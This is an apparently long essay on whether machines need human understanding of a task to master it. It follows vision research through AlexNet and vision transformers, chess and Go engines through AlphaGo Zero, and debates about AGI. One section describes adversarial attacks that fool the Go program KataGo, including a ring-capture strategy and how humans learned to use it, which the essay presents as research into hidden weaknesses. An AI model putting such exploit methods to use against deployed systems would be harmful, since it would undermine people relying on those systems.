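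Nobody managed to get reliable 3-D models out of ordinary photographs and use them to recognise objects. The obvious alternative was to classify a picture by measuring its features. This works if pictures of the same kind of thing have similar features, so that they fall in a single compact region when plotted by those features. Marr thought the world was too complex for that without rigid control of the lighting, the viewpoint and the range of objects. Even handwritten numerals were hard to classify this way, because a 5 can change gradually into a 6 as a corner disappears and a gap narrows, and almost no single feature is necessary for either.

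### Features designed by hand

By the 2000s most researchers were using features anyway. LeCun (2010), who had worked on neural networks for vision since the 1980s, described the usual recogniser in a set of slides. A hand-crafted program extracted features from the picture, and a simple, general-purpose classifier learned from examples which features went with which category.

*Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) describes the best-known features, SIFT, in full. The program blurs a picture by different amounts and finds spots that stand out at some level of blur. It then records the directions in which brightness changes around each spot, measured relative to the spot's size and main direction. The description therefore stays the same when the object is larger or the picture is rotated, and it changes little when the viewpoint or lighting shifts moderately.

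HOG, which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced in 2005 to find pedestrians, divides the picture into small cells. For each cell it adds up how much the brightness changes in each direction, then rescales the totals using those of neighbouring cells. If the totals for two directions are 20 and 10, doubling the light makes them 40 and 20, but their shares are still two-thirds and one-third.

These designs drew on an understanding of how vision works, mostly of light and geometry. They took into account that an object looks bigger when it is nearer, and that outlines survive a change of lighting better than raw brightness does. Lowe also borrowed from neuroscience, modelling SIFT's tolerance of small shifts on cells in the visual cortex. But neither design specified what makes something a bicycle, so the classifier had to learn it.

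LeCun (2008), in *Deep Learning*, conceded that systems with hand-designed features were the only kind that worked with 30 training examples per category. He also saw the approach's limit, writing, "We can't build the second layer features by hand!" A designer can guess that edges matter, but has little idea which combinations of edges to look for next.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

Learning those features required far more pictures. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues released ImageNet in 2009, and it eventually held more than 15 million hand-labelled photographs. She met a lot of doubt about its value. "Pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data", she recalled, as quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

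An annual contest used 1,000 of ImageNet's categories and about 1.2 million training pictures. Programs made five guesses for each test picture and were counted as wrong only if all five were incorrect. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto, now known as AlexNet, won with an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers that used hand-designed features.

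*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue) describes AlexNet, which has eight layers of adjustable weights. The first five are convolutional, meaning that each applies the same small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in the picture, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to one anywhere else. The last three layers combine the results and give a probability for each category.

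Sharing filters greatly reduces the number of weights a layer needs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has about 35,000 weights. If each of the layer's 290,400 nodes had its own weight for each of the 150,528 numbers in the picture, the layer would need about 44 billion.

The network had 60 million weights and trained for five to six days on two graphics cards made for video games. To stop it from memorising the training pictures, the team showed it randomly cropped and mirrored versions, and randomly switched off half the nodes in two layers at each step. The winning entry averaged seven networks, two of which had also trained on the rest of ImageNet. A single network had an error rate of 18.2 percent, which would still have won easily.

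According to the prologue, most vision researchers had believed that people must design a vision system by hand, based on "a detailed understanding of the nature of the task". They thought a network could never learn to classify objects in natural pictures just from labelled examples. This is the winners' description of their opponents, but they support it with an example. A leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system.

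The result impressed the researchers who heard it presented, though some wondered whether it would carry over to harder tasks, such as finding every object in a scene. They tested this, and within a year or two most of the field had switched to neural networks. By 2015 better networks had cut the error rate to about a third of AlexNet's, close to human performance.

### How much understanding went in

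The claim that examples alone would never be enough turned out to be wrong. The reviewers who rejected LeCun's paper were right that a trained network is not a theory of vision, but that was no reason to expect the network to fail.

AlexNet also refutes Marr's claim about features. Its last step is a simple classifier that uses 4,096 features, and in the space of those features each category does occupy a single region without dents or holes. Marr was right that no one could choose such features by looking at numerals and noting corners and gaps. He had also written that finding a better representation was the more promising way forward, but he wrongly expected that people would have to find it.

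A defender of the older view can reply that people supplied an important part of the design and took it from the brain. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Cells they called simple responded to an edge at a particular angle in a particular place, while cells they called complex responded to such an edge over a range of places. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built the neocognitron, a network with alternating layers of simple and complex cells, and LeCun later trained similar networks with gradient descent. In another set of slides, LeCun (2010) labelled this family of networks the "Multistage Hubel-Wiesel Architecture".

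Hubel and Wiesel's findings suggested how to arrange AlexNet's layers, which is a good objection to the claim that its builders knew nothing about seeing. It is much weaker evidence that they had to know how seeing works. The weights in every layer came from training, and Marr, who knew the findings well, complained that they explained little about how to detect edges or why one would want to.

Later networks also dropped most of the design features drawn from studies of the cat's visual cortex. In 2020, researchers at Google cut pictures into small square patches and gave them to a transformer, the design that had worked for language. It did worse than good convolutional networks when they trained it only on ImageNet's 1.2 million pictures, but as well or better when they first trained it on about 300 million pictures.

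| System | What people designed | What training set |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT or HOG with a classifier | The features | How much each feature counts towards each category |
| AlexNet (2012) | Layers of small filters, each applied everywhere | The filters and the classifier |
| Vision transformer (2020) | Cutting the picture into patches | Almost everything else, including which patches to combine |

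Knowledge about vision substituted for data. It mattered a great deal in 2012, when a million labelled pictures was a large dataset, and less once builders had hundreds of millions. This supports the modest claim that without Hubel and Wiesel's work, the field might have had to wait several more years for larger datasets and faster computers.

### Networks as models of the visual cortex

After training AlexNet, the Toronto team found that its first layer had learned filters nobody had specified. Some responded to edges and stripes at particular angles, much like Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells, and others responded to blobs of colour. Quite different learning methods also produce such filters from natural pictures, so the resemblance to simple cells is less remarkable than it looks. These filters seem to be a good way to describe pictures, whether in a brain or a machine.

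Daniel Yamins and colleagues made a stronger comparison in 2014. They showed the same pictures to macaque monkeys and to many networks. For each recording site in a monkey's brain, they looked for a weighted sum of a network's nodes that matched the responses to some of the pictures, then tested it on the others. Networks that were better at naming objects also predicted the responses better, although they had not been trained on brain data. The best network accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the inferior temporal cortex, an area near the end of the visual pathway. In this case, people built the machine first and then used it to study vision.

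In 2018 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found that among the more accurate networks, better recognition no longer went with better predictions of brain responses. Drew Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the most accurate networks had become worse models of the inferior temporal cortex than some older ones. Other researchers compared networks of very different designs with human brain scans and found that many predicted the responses about equally well. A network can therefore predict brain responses fairly well without working the way the brain does.

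A 2019 experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed how differently people and neural networks can recognise objects. They made pictures in which shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people went by shape about 96 percent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, went by shape only 22 percent of the time and otherwise went by texture. The researchers then repainted the ImageNet pictures in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A network trained on these went by shape 81 percent of the time. In 2023 a very large vision transformer from Google reached 87 percent.

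Until these tests, many people assumed that the networks recognised objects by building shapes out of edges. They were using networks nearly as accurate as people on ordinary photographs without knowing what the networks relied on. This supports the safety claim, but not the claim that seeing must be analysed first. A network that relies on fur may fail on a drawing or a statue, and a high score on photographs would not reveal this weakness.

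### Machine vision in 2026

AI models now describe photographs, read handwriting and answer questions about charts, and driverless taxis navigate traffic using cameras and other sensors. These systems far exceed what the Summer Vision Project set out to achieve.

The weaknesses would have surprised Papert's summer workers. In a 2025 test, people read 89 percent of analogue clocks correctly and the best AI model read 13 percent. That gap may not last, because developers can generate as many practice clocks as they like. People can still often fool a network by changing a picture in ways a human viewer would hardly notice. Video has been harder. In 2025, researchers at Meta tested models on pairs of clips, one of which showed something physically impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Most models did no better than guessing, while people were almost always right.

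LeCun spent more than ten years trying to get networks to learn how the world works by predicting what happens next in a video. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that this has turned out to be "much harder than from text". A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the number of words is limited. But even a black-and-white frame of 100 by 100 pixels has 2^10,000 possible versions, a number with more than 3,000 digits. Most of the detail in the next frame, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, also can't be predicted from the earlier frames.

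Developers can get around the huge number of possible frames by having a model predict each frame piece by piece, and video generators built in various ways already produce realistic clips. LeCun thinks that cutting video into word-like pieces "doesn't work that well" as a way of learning how the world behaves. He would rather train one network to summarise each scene, leaving out unpredictable details, and another to predict the next summary. However, the first network can make prediction trivial by giving every scene the same summary. LeCun now runs a company, AMI Labs, and has an interest in this approach succeeding. Like Marr, he thinks a great deal depends on what a description of a scene includes and omits, but he expects training to settle that, whereas Marr relied on theorists.

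## Chess and Go: the claim that machines must play as people think

Programmers could type in a chess position exactly, so they avoided the difficulties of computer vision. The rules fit on a page. The machine only had to choose a good move, which many people regarded as thinking in its purest form.

### A premise that both sides shared

In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Their program, NSS, pursued goals that human players have, such as protecting the king and controlling the centre, and it examined very few positions. They were optimistic about chess, but expected to succeed by working out how people play.

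Hofstadter was more doubtful, and guessed in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that there would never be chess programs that could beat everyone. Anything that good would be one of the "programs of general intelligence", he wrote, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, who quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, remembers finding it far-fetched even at the time. But plenty of experts had doubts about chess machines. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, a panel at a 1984 computing conference could not agree on whether a computer would ever beat the best human player. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, said in 1989 that a computer able to beat the champion could also write the best plays, which he thought impossible.

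Newell, Shaw and Simon disagreed with Hofstadter about how soon a machine might become chess champion, but all four reasoned from how people play. People need a good deal of general intelligence to excel at chess, so all four assumed that a machine would need it too.

### Dreyfus and MacHack

Dreyfus also compared programs with people, but his remarks on chess are often misreported. In 1965 he reported that a ten-year-old beginner had beaten NSS in 35 moves. A blog post by CASTAC, a group of anthropologists who study technology, gives the later version, that he believed no computer could beat a human, even a child.

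He did write that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which was too harsh. A program by a group of MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962, according to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*. Richard Greenblatt, an MIT programmer and a good chess player, studied that program and decided he could do better. He added fifty rules of thumb from his own knowledge of the game and called the result MacHack VI.

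Dreyfus played MacHack at MIT in 1967 and lost. *MacHack Attack* describes how he threatened the machine's queen, but the machine kept giving check with that queen until it could attack his king and queen at once and exchange queens. It eventually checkmated him in the middle of the board. A computing newsletter ran the headline "A Ten Year Old Can Beat the Machine", attributed it to Dreyfus, and added that the machine could beat Dreyfus.

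The game refuted only the claim that people wrongly attributed to Dreyfus. Greenblatt remarked that Dreyfus wasn't a particularly good player, and ChessBase puts MacHack at only about the level of a local club player. Dreyfus's actual forecast, that chess programs would make only limited progress, held up for longer.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½–2½ in May 1997. It generated the legal moves in a position, the replies to them, the replies to those, and so on. It then scored the positions at the end of each line and worked backwards, assuming that each player would choose their best move.

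Suppose White has two possible moves. After the first, Black can choose between positions worth +3 and −1 to White. After the second, Black can choose between +1 and 0. Black will pick the lower number each time, so the first move is worth −1 and the second 0, and White should play the second.

Suppose a third move allows a reply that leads to −2. The machine can discard that move without examining the other replies, because it is already worse than the second move. Programmers call this alpha-beta pruning, and the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* lists Newell and Simon among the several people who invented it independently.

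Pruning greatly reduces the number of positions a program must examine. With about 35 legal moves a turn, looking six moves ahead for each side produces 35¹² final positions, which would have taken Deep Blue more than 500 years to examine. If the program always tries the best move first, pruning cuts this to about 2 × 35⁶ positions, which would have taken about 18 seconds. Real programs don't order moves perfectly, but they come close enough to make deep searches practical.

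The rest of the speed came from hardware. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, reports that each of the special chips he designed searched 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Deep Blue had 480 of them and averaged about 200 million positions a second. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, puts Kasparov's rate at two positions a second.

People wrote the formula that produced the scores. It had about 8,000 terms, covering things like pawn structure and king safety. The team tried to include every consideration in the chess books, then added terms to correct known weaknesses of computers. Grandmasters helped them test it and prepare opening moves.

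Deep Blue's designers understood their system well. They had written its rules and could trace a move back to the scores that produced it, though doing so by hand would have taken impractically long. But they had not explained how people play. Hofstadter made this complaint in an interview excerpted in Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think*. He asked whether we learn anything about how we play chess from Deep Blue's skill, and answered "No."

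In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. Deep Blue counts against that guess, because it could beat anyone at chess but could do nothing else. Newell, Shaw and Simon were also wrong to think that building a successful chess machine would mean reaching the core of human intellect, since IBM built one without getting anywhere near it.

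Chess is a counterexample to premise 2 only on the strict reading, which requires builders to know how people do the task. Deep Blue's team knew a way of playing chess well and programmed it explicitly, though they didn't play that way themselves.

### A hundred years for Go

Attention then moved to Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. They capture groups of stones by surrounding them, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

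Two months after Kasparov's defeat, *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (Johnson, 1997) reported in the *New York Times* that an amateur with about a year's experience could beat the best Go programs. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and fan of the game, told Johnson that it might be "a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. A Taiwanese foundation had offered $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion by 2000.

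One reason for the pessimism was the number of possible moves. A Go player has about 200 choices on a typical turn, so four moves lead to 1.6 billion positions, compared with about 1.5 million in chess. Johnson estimated that even with pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look 14 moves ahead.

The other problem was how to judge the positions at the end of the search, and a faster computer would not have solved it. In chess, counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning. In Go, a single stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, and players who seem to be behind may be about to capture half the board. Experts judge these positions by recognising patterns, often without being able to explain how.

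David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs of the time, concluded that "You have to make a program play smart like a person." He had given his program about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking weak groups, which narrowed its options to between five and ten moves a turn, but it still played badly. He still held this view in 2002, when he said that a strong Go program would teach us more than a chess program about making computers think like people (The Kurzweil Library, *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future*, 2002).

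Some forecasters were less pessimistic. In *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007, Hsu predicted that a machine using much the same heavy search as Deep Blue could reach world-champion level at Go within ten years. Rémi Coulom, a French computer scientist who wrote a leading Go program, guessed in 2014 that it would take perhaps another ten years. A computer beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Hsu was right about the date, although the winning program relied on trained neural networks, which he had not expected to be necessary.

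### Judging a position without knowing how

In 2006, Coulom had already introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which replaces expert judgement of a position with many quick trial games. In the simplest version, the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, when the points are easy to count. If Black wins 70 of 100 random games from a position, that position is probably good for Black.

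The program builds a tree of possible moves and repeats four steps many thousands of times:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the most promising moves already in the tree.
2. Add a new position at the end of that line.
3. Play a random game from there to the finish.
4. Record the result for every move along the line.

To decide which move is most promising, the program balances how well each one has done against how seldom it has tried it. A common formula is

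score = wins / tries + c × √(ln N / tries)

where N is the total number of tries from that position and c controls how willing the program is to explore. Suppose c is 1, move A has won 6 games out of 10, and move B has won 1 out of 2. Move A scores 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and move B scores 0.5 + 1.11 = 1.61, so the program tries B next. If B keeps losing, its score falls and the program returns to A. When time runs out, it usually plays the move it has tried most often.

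In 2007 Scientific American's *Silicon Smackdown* reported that a new Go algorithm could take on strong human players. Such programs improved for several more years but remained below professional level. Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, won its first game against the German amateur Franz-Josef Dickhut in 2014 but lost the match. Random games gave better results than Fotland's 1,100 patterns, even though nobody had worked out how experts sense that a group is alive.

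### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, combined tree search with neural networks in AlphaGo. The team first trained a policy network, which gives a probability for each possible move, on about 30 million positions from online games between strong human players. The network then predicted the human move 57 percent of the time.

The team then copied this network and improved the copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself and making it more likely to choose moves that had led to wins. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. It also played millions of games against itself, and the team used positions from these games to train a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a given position.

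During a game, AlphaGo used the policy network to choose which moves to explore. It evaluated new positions by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played to the end. The original policy network guided the search better than the improved one, perhaps because people consider a wider range of good moves.

Wikipedia's *Computer Go* lists AlphaGo's results. The program beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1, losing the fourth game. In May 2017 a stronger version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in a three-game match.

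AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started with random weights and trained without human games. A defender of the older view could therefore not say, as they could of AlphaGo, that it had taken its understanding from the people whose games it copied.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network that produces both a policy and a value. For each move in a practice game, the program runs 1,600 steps of tree search guided by the network. Suppose the network initially gives a move a 10 percent probability, but the search keeps finding good results there and spends 1,200 of its 1,600 steps on it. Training then shifts the network's probability for that move towards 75 percent. Training also shifts the network's value estimates towards the game's actual result. The improved network makes the next search better, which in turn provides better training targets.

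After three days and 4.9 million practice games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It had rediscovered many of the standard sequences that people play in the corners and had come to play some new ones more often than those.

| | Deep Blue (1997) | AlphaGo (2016) | AlphaGo Zero (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it judges positions | A formula written by people | A trained value network and quick games | The trained network alone |
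| How it picks moves to explore | Nearly all legal moves, with pruning | A network trained on human games | A network trained on its own searches |
| Information about the position | Features chosen by people | The stones, plus features chosen by people | The stones and recent moves |
| Use of human games | Prepared openings | About 30 million positions | None |

Between AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, the team removed the human games, the hand-made features (such as the number of empty points next to a group) and the quick simulated games, which had relied on patterns chosen by people. They kept the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. They also knew a lot about search and about training networks. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, stopped using rotations and reflections. It learned chess and the Japanese game shogi in the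 same way and beat the best existing programs at both.

Premise 2 therefore fails for Go, even on the loose reading. In 1997 nobody knew a workable procedure for playing champion-level Go. The builders knew how to train a network to find one, so they did not have to discover it and write it down themselves. Fotland was right that a Go program needed something like an expert's eye for patterns, but he assumed that a programmer would have to code it by hand.

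### How to beat a superhuman program

AlphaGo Zero learned some parts of Go in a different order from people. Beginners soon learn about ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board, but AlphaGo Zero mastered them only late in its training. ELF OpenGo, a program that Facebook trained in a similar way, often mishandled them even after it could beat professionals, as *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes.

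Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, searched for weaknesses in KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an opponent, called an adversary, by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the weights. It learned only from its own moves, so it was learning to beat KataGo, not to imitate it.

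The researchers' first adversary tricked KataGo, which was playing without search, into passing too early and ending the game while behind on points. They blocked this with a simple rule and trained a second adversary, using about 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often collapses one move before KataGo loses the ring.

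The adversary won 97 percent of games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. But human amateurs easily beat the adversary.

Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. Pelrine won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an internet server. Pelrine also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

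KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The old adversary then won almost no games, but after Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47 percent of games against the updated program. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested more thorough defences. The table gives results for programs examining 65,536 positions per move.

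| Defence | How often a new ring attack won |
|---|---|
| More practice from ring positions, up to May 2024 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new adversaries | 42% |
| A transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network | 78% |

Another attack led a December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. It won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched much less, though still enough to be superhuman. The defences helped, because new attacks usually took more computing than before, but none made the program as hard to fool as a person. A human expert could still carry out several of the attacks by hand.

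Nobody knows exactly why KataGo misjudges rings. Its developer suspected that a convolutional network checks whether a group is safe by combining local information, a method that might fail on a large ring. The transformer lost to the same kind of attack, which counts against this explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never reach the positions that would expose its mistakes.

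The forecasts were about beating human champions, and AlphaGo beat Lee and Ke. Pelrine can consistently beat one of the best programs, but that doesn't undo those results. Amateurs who have learned the trick still lose if they play normally.

But the attacks do support a safety claim. People had used KataGo as a playing partner and teacher since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before. KataGo's enormous number of wins showed that it was strong against ordinary opponents, but not how it decides that a group is safe, so anyone relying on that judgement could not know where it would fail.

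### Learning chess from AlphaZero

Other researchers have tried to understand such programs by looking inside them. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in the chess version's network. They tried to predict each of many concepts, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, from a weighted sum of the values in a single layer. They repeated this for every layer and for different stages of training.

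The predictions were poor at first. After about 32,000 of the million training steps, many concepts became much easier to read from the network, although it had not been trained on human games or chess books. McGrath and colleagues warned that their results were far from a complete understanding. Reading a concept from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose moves.

A later study suggests that human concepts cover only part of what such networks compute. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 percent in deeper ones.

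Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that people did not already have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for simple patterns in the network's values that were consistently stronger in the preferred line. They treated each pattern as a possible concept.

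They then discarded most of the candidate concepts. To be kept, a concept had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new examples of it after training on others. It also had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's games better than those in human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to learn the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts.

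In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, so that the opponent would push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn move left the opponent's king slightly exposed, enough for AlphaZero to justify sacrificing its queen a few moves later.

The grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one of them by only a single puzzle. Results got better on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. This is weak evidence, because there were only four players and no comparison group. The final puzzles may also have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to look for odd moves. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

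If the result holds up, people gained some understanding of chess from a machine that already played better than they did. They learned from examples, much as people acquire tacit knowledge, and the researchers found the concepts hard to put into words without oversimplifying them.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

Deep Blue had proved Hofstadter's guess about chess wrong, but for years he regarded such machines as a distraction from the study of the mind. In a 2023 interview, which *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on Deep Learning and AI* transcribes in part, he described machines reaching one goal after another that had once seemed out of reach, including beating Kasparov and then the best Go players. Language models had shaken him most. He said in a passage quoted in *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk* that the progress had been "so unexpected that it has caught me off guard".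 He now feared that machines would make humanity insignificant.

Hofstadter also concluded that the human mind was less mysterious and less complicated than he had imagined when he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. The machines' success doesn't establish this, because a mind could be as complicated as he first thought and still have abilities that training can reproduce without anyone explaining them.

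## General intelligence: the claim that a theory must come first

A critic can concede the examples of chess, Go, translation and vision and still say that general intelligence is different. On this view, each of those programs needed only a method specific to its task, but a machine that can take on any task needs whatever lets people do so, and nobody has a theory of that. Writers who argue this way disagree about which theory is missing. Some want a science of the brain, others want a philosophy of creativity or a theory of intelligence itself, and two think the necessary mathematics can never exist.

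There is no agreed test for AGI, so nobody can judge most of these claims directly. But each depends on a premise about how machines get their abilities, which we can check against existing machines.

### The complexity brake

The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted a "singularity" by 2045, when machines would far exceed human intelligence and change would become too fast to foresee. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him, replied in October 2011. Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, allowed that it might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. Their argument runs:

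1. Machines more intelligent than people would need the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. Without a deep scientific understanding of cognition, "we can't create the software".
3. That understanding comes slowly, because each advance reveals more that needs explaining.
4. So the software will not exist by 2045.

They called premise 3 the complexity brake. They wrote that brain science advances through unpredictable insights followed by slow laboratory work, and that it does not speed up on schedule as computer chips had.

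*Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015), a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, shows that premise 2 had two possible exceptions. Engineers might copy a brain or build an equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought copying would fail because even a perfect scan is useless to someone who doesn't know how the scanned parts behave. They thought AI research was a long way from building an equivalent, and that the complexity brake would slow it too. AI Impacts judged that Allen and Greaves's article gave too little evidence about how fast either science was progressing to support a date.

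Two replies appeared within a week or so. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, rejected premise 2 outright and wrote that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. *Kurzweil responds* (Press and Appearances, 2011) reprints the opening of the other reply, in which Kurzweil complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. Kurzweil's main argument was against premise 3. The compressed human genome contains about 50 million bytes of information, far too little to specify hundreds of trillions of connections one by one. He concluded that the brain's basic design must repeat itself a great deal and be simpler than it looks.

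Kurzweil's figure limits how long a description of the design has to be, but not the time it takes to find or understand one. Thompson's evolved circuit took 1,800 bits (225 bytes) to describe completely, but after much work Thompson still could not fully explain it.

The forecast for 2045 isn't due yet. Software with a wide range of intellectual abilities would refute premise 2 if its builders had no deep understanding of cognition, and language models fit that description. Their builders took the third route, building from scratch, and the complexity brake did not hold them back as Allen and Greaves had expected. Brain science is still slow, as Allen and Greaves said, but the builders did not wait for it. A defender can point out that today's models have not set off a singularity, so the forecast could still prove right, but the reason given for it would still be wrong.

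### Deutsch's missing philosophy

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford who founded the theory of quantum computing, has no doubt that AGI is possible. A computer can in principle simulate any physical system, and a brain is one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) and an essay for the magazine *Aeon* (2012), he argued that the obstacle is philosophical, because nobody can explain how people create new explanations. He thought a single idea might be all that was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone had ever had. The argument has four steps:

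1. General intelligence is the ability to create new explanations.
2. People do this by guessing and then criticising their guesses, without a fixed goal that settles which guess is right.
3. A program trained to meet a fixed goal therefore cannot have this ability.
4. So builders need to know how creativity works before they can program it, and nobody knows.

Deutsch set out steps 2 and 3 most fully in a 2019 essay, *Beyond Reward and Punishment*. He argued that the usual mathematics of learning from evidence can choose between existing guesses but cannot supply a new one. He used chess engines as his example of the wrong approach. Every improvement since Turing's first design, he wrote, had further narrowed the program's search to lines of play that lead to winning, whereas a general intelligence could lose interest in winning, play for an amusing position, or invent another game. He concluded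 that anyone who wants AGI will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

Step 3 does not follow from step 2, because a system need not adopt the goal used to train it. Natural selection depends only on how many offspring organisms leave, yet it produced people who write symphonies and people who decide not to have children. Deutsch calls the evolution of our ancestors the only known case of thought beginning. He considered evolving an AGI from simpler programs in a virtual world, but objected that success would involve vast suffering. That is a reason not to try the experiment, but it doesn't show that the experiment would fail. His essay therefore leaves open a way to produce creativity without a theory of it.

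It is hard to say what Deutsch would accept as a refutation. He rejects the Turing test because a judge may stay unsure for a long time about a program nowhere near being a person. A test of disobedience would be paradoxical, since pupils could earn extra credit by skipping it. He did, however, expect people to recognize an AGI when they saw one.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, later proposed a firmer test to Deutsch. A future model called GPT-8 would have to solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum theory, and explain how it did so and why it had picked that problem. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. The model's reason for picking the problem matters to him because he thinks human thinking is mostly "about choosing motivations".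 If a model passed and its builders still had no theory of creativity, that would refute step 4 on terms he had accepted.

### Yudkowsky, Hanson and neural networks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded an institute to study the dangers of advanced AI, thought the missing theory was a theory of intelligence itself. His 2008 post "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence" describes a conversation with someone who admired neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky answered that a builder's ignorance is a fact about the builder and cannot make the machine work better. He was right, but it doesn't follow that a machine can't work if its builder doesn't understand it. He had made a similar case a year earlier in "Artificial Addition", a parable about people who build calculators without understanding arithmetic.

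Yudkowsky conceded that some blind methods would eventually work. His argument is therefore that understanding is the quicker way, together with a warning about safety. Building very general AI by a blind method while the theory was still missing would refute the claim about speed.

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky on the same blog that year, expected people to copy brains before they understood them. He thought copying would require detailed scans and a good model of how each type of brain cell responds to signals, but no account of how the whole brain thinks. So he rejected the claim that understanding must come first, at least for copies. But he did not expect a machine to learn what it needed from raw data. In a post that December he praised Cyc, Lenat's hand-entered collection of common sense, and agreed that programs learn slowly because they have so little knowledge.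 Language models start with no knowledge and learn from raw text, so both men had overlooked the method that worked, although they were arguing from opposite sides.

In another 2008 post, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had been "failing" to produce real AI for thirty years, though he added that this alone didn't justify any conclusions. But in a 2023 TED talk, he described modern AI systems as "giant, inscrutable matrices" that engineers nudge until they inexplicably start working. He guessed that something smarter than humanity would emerge after zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer.

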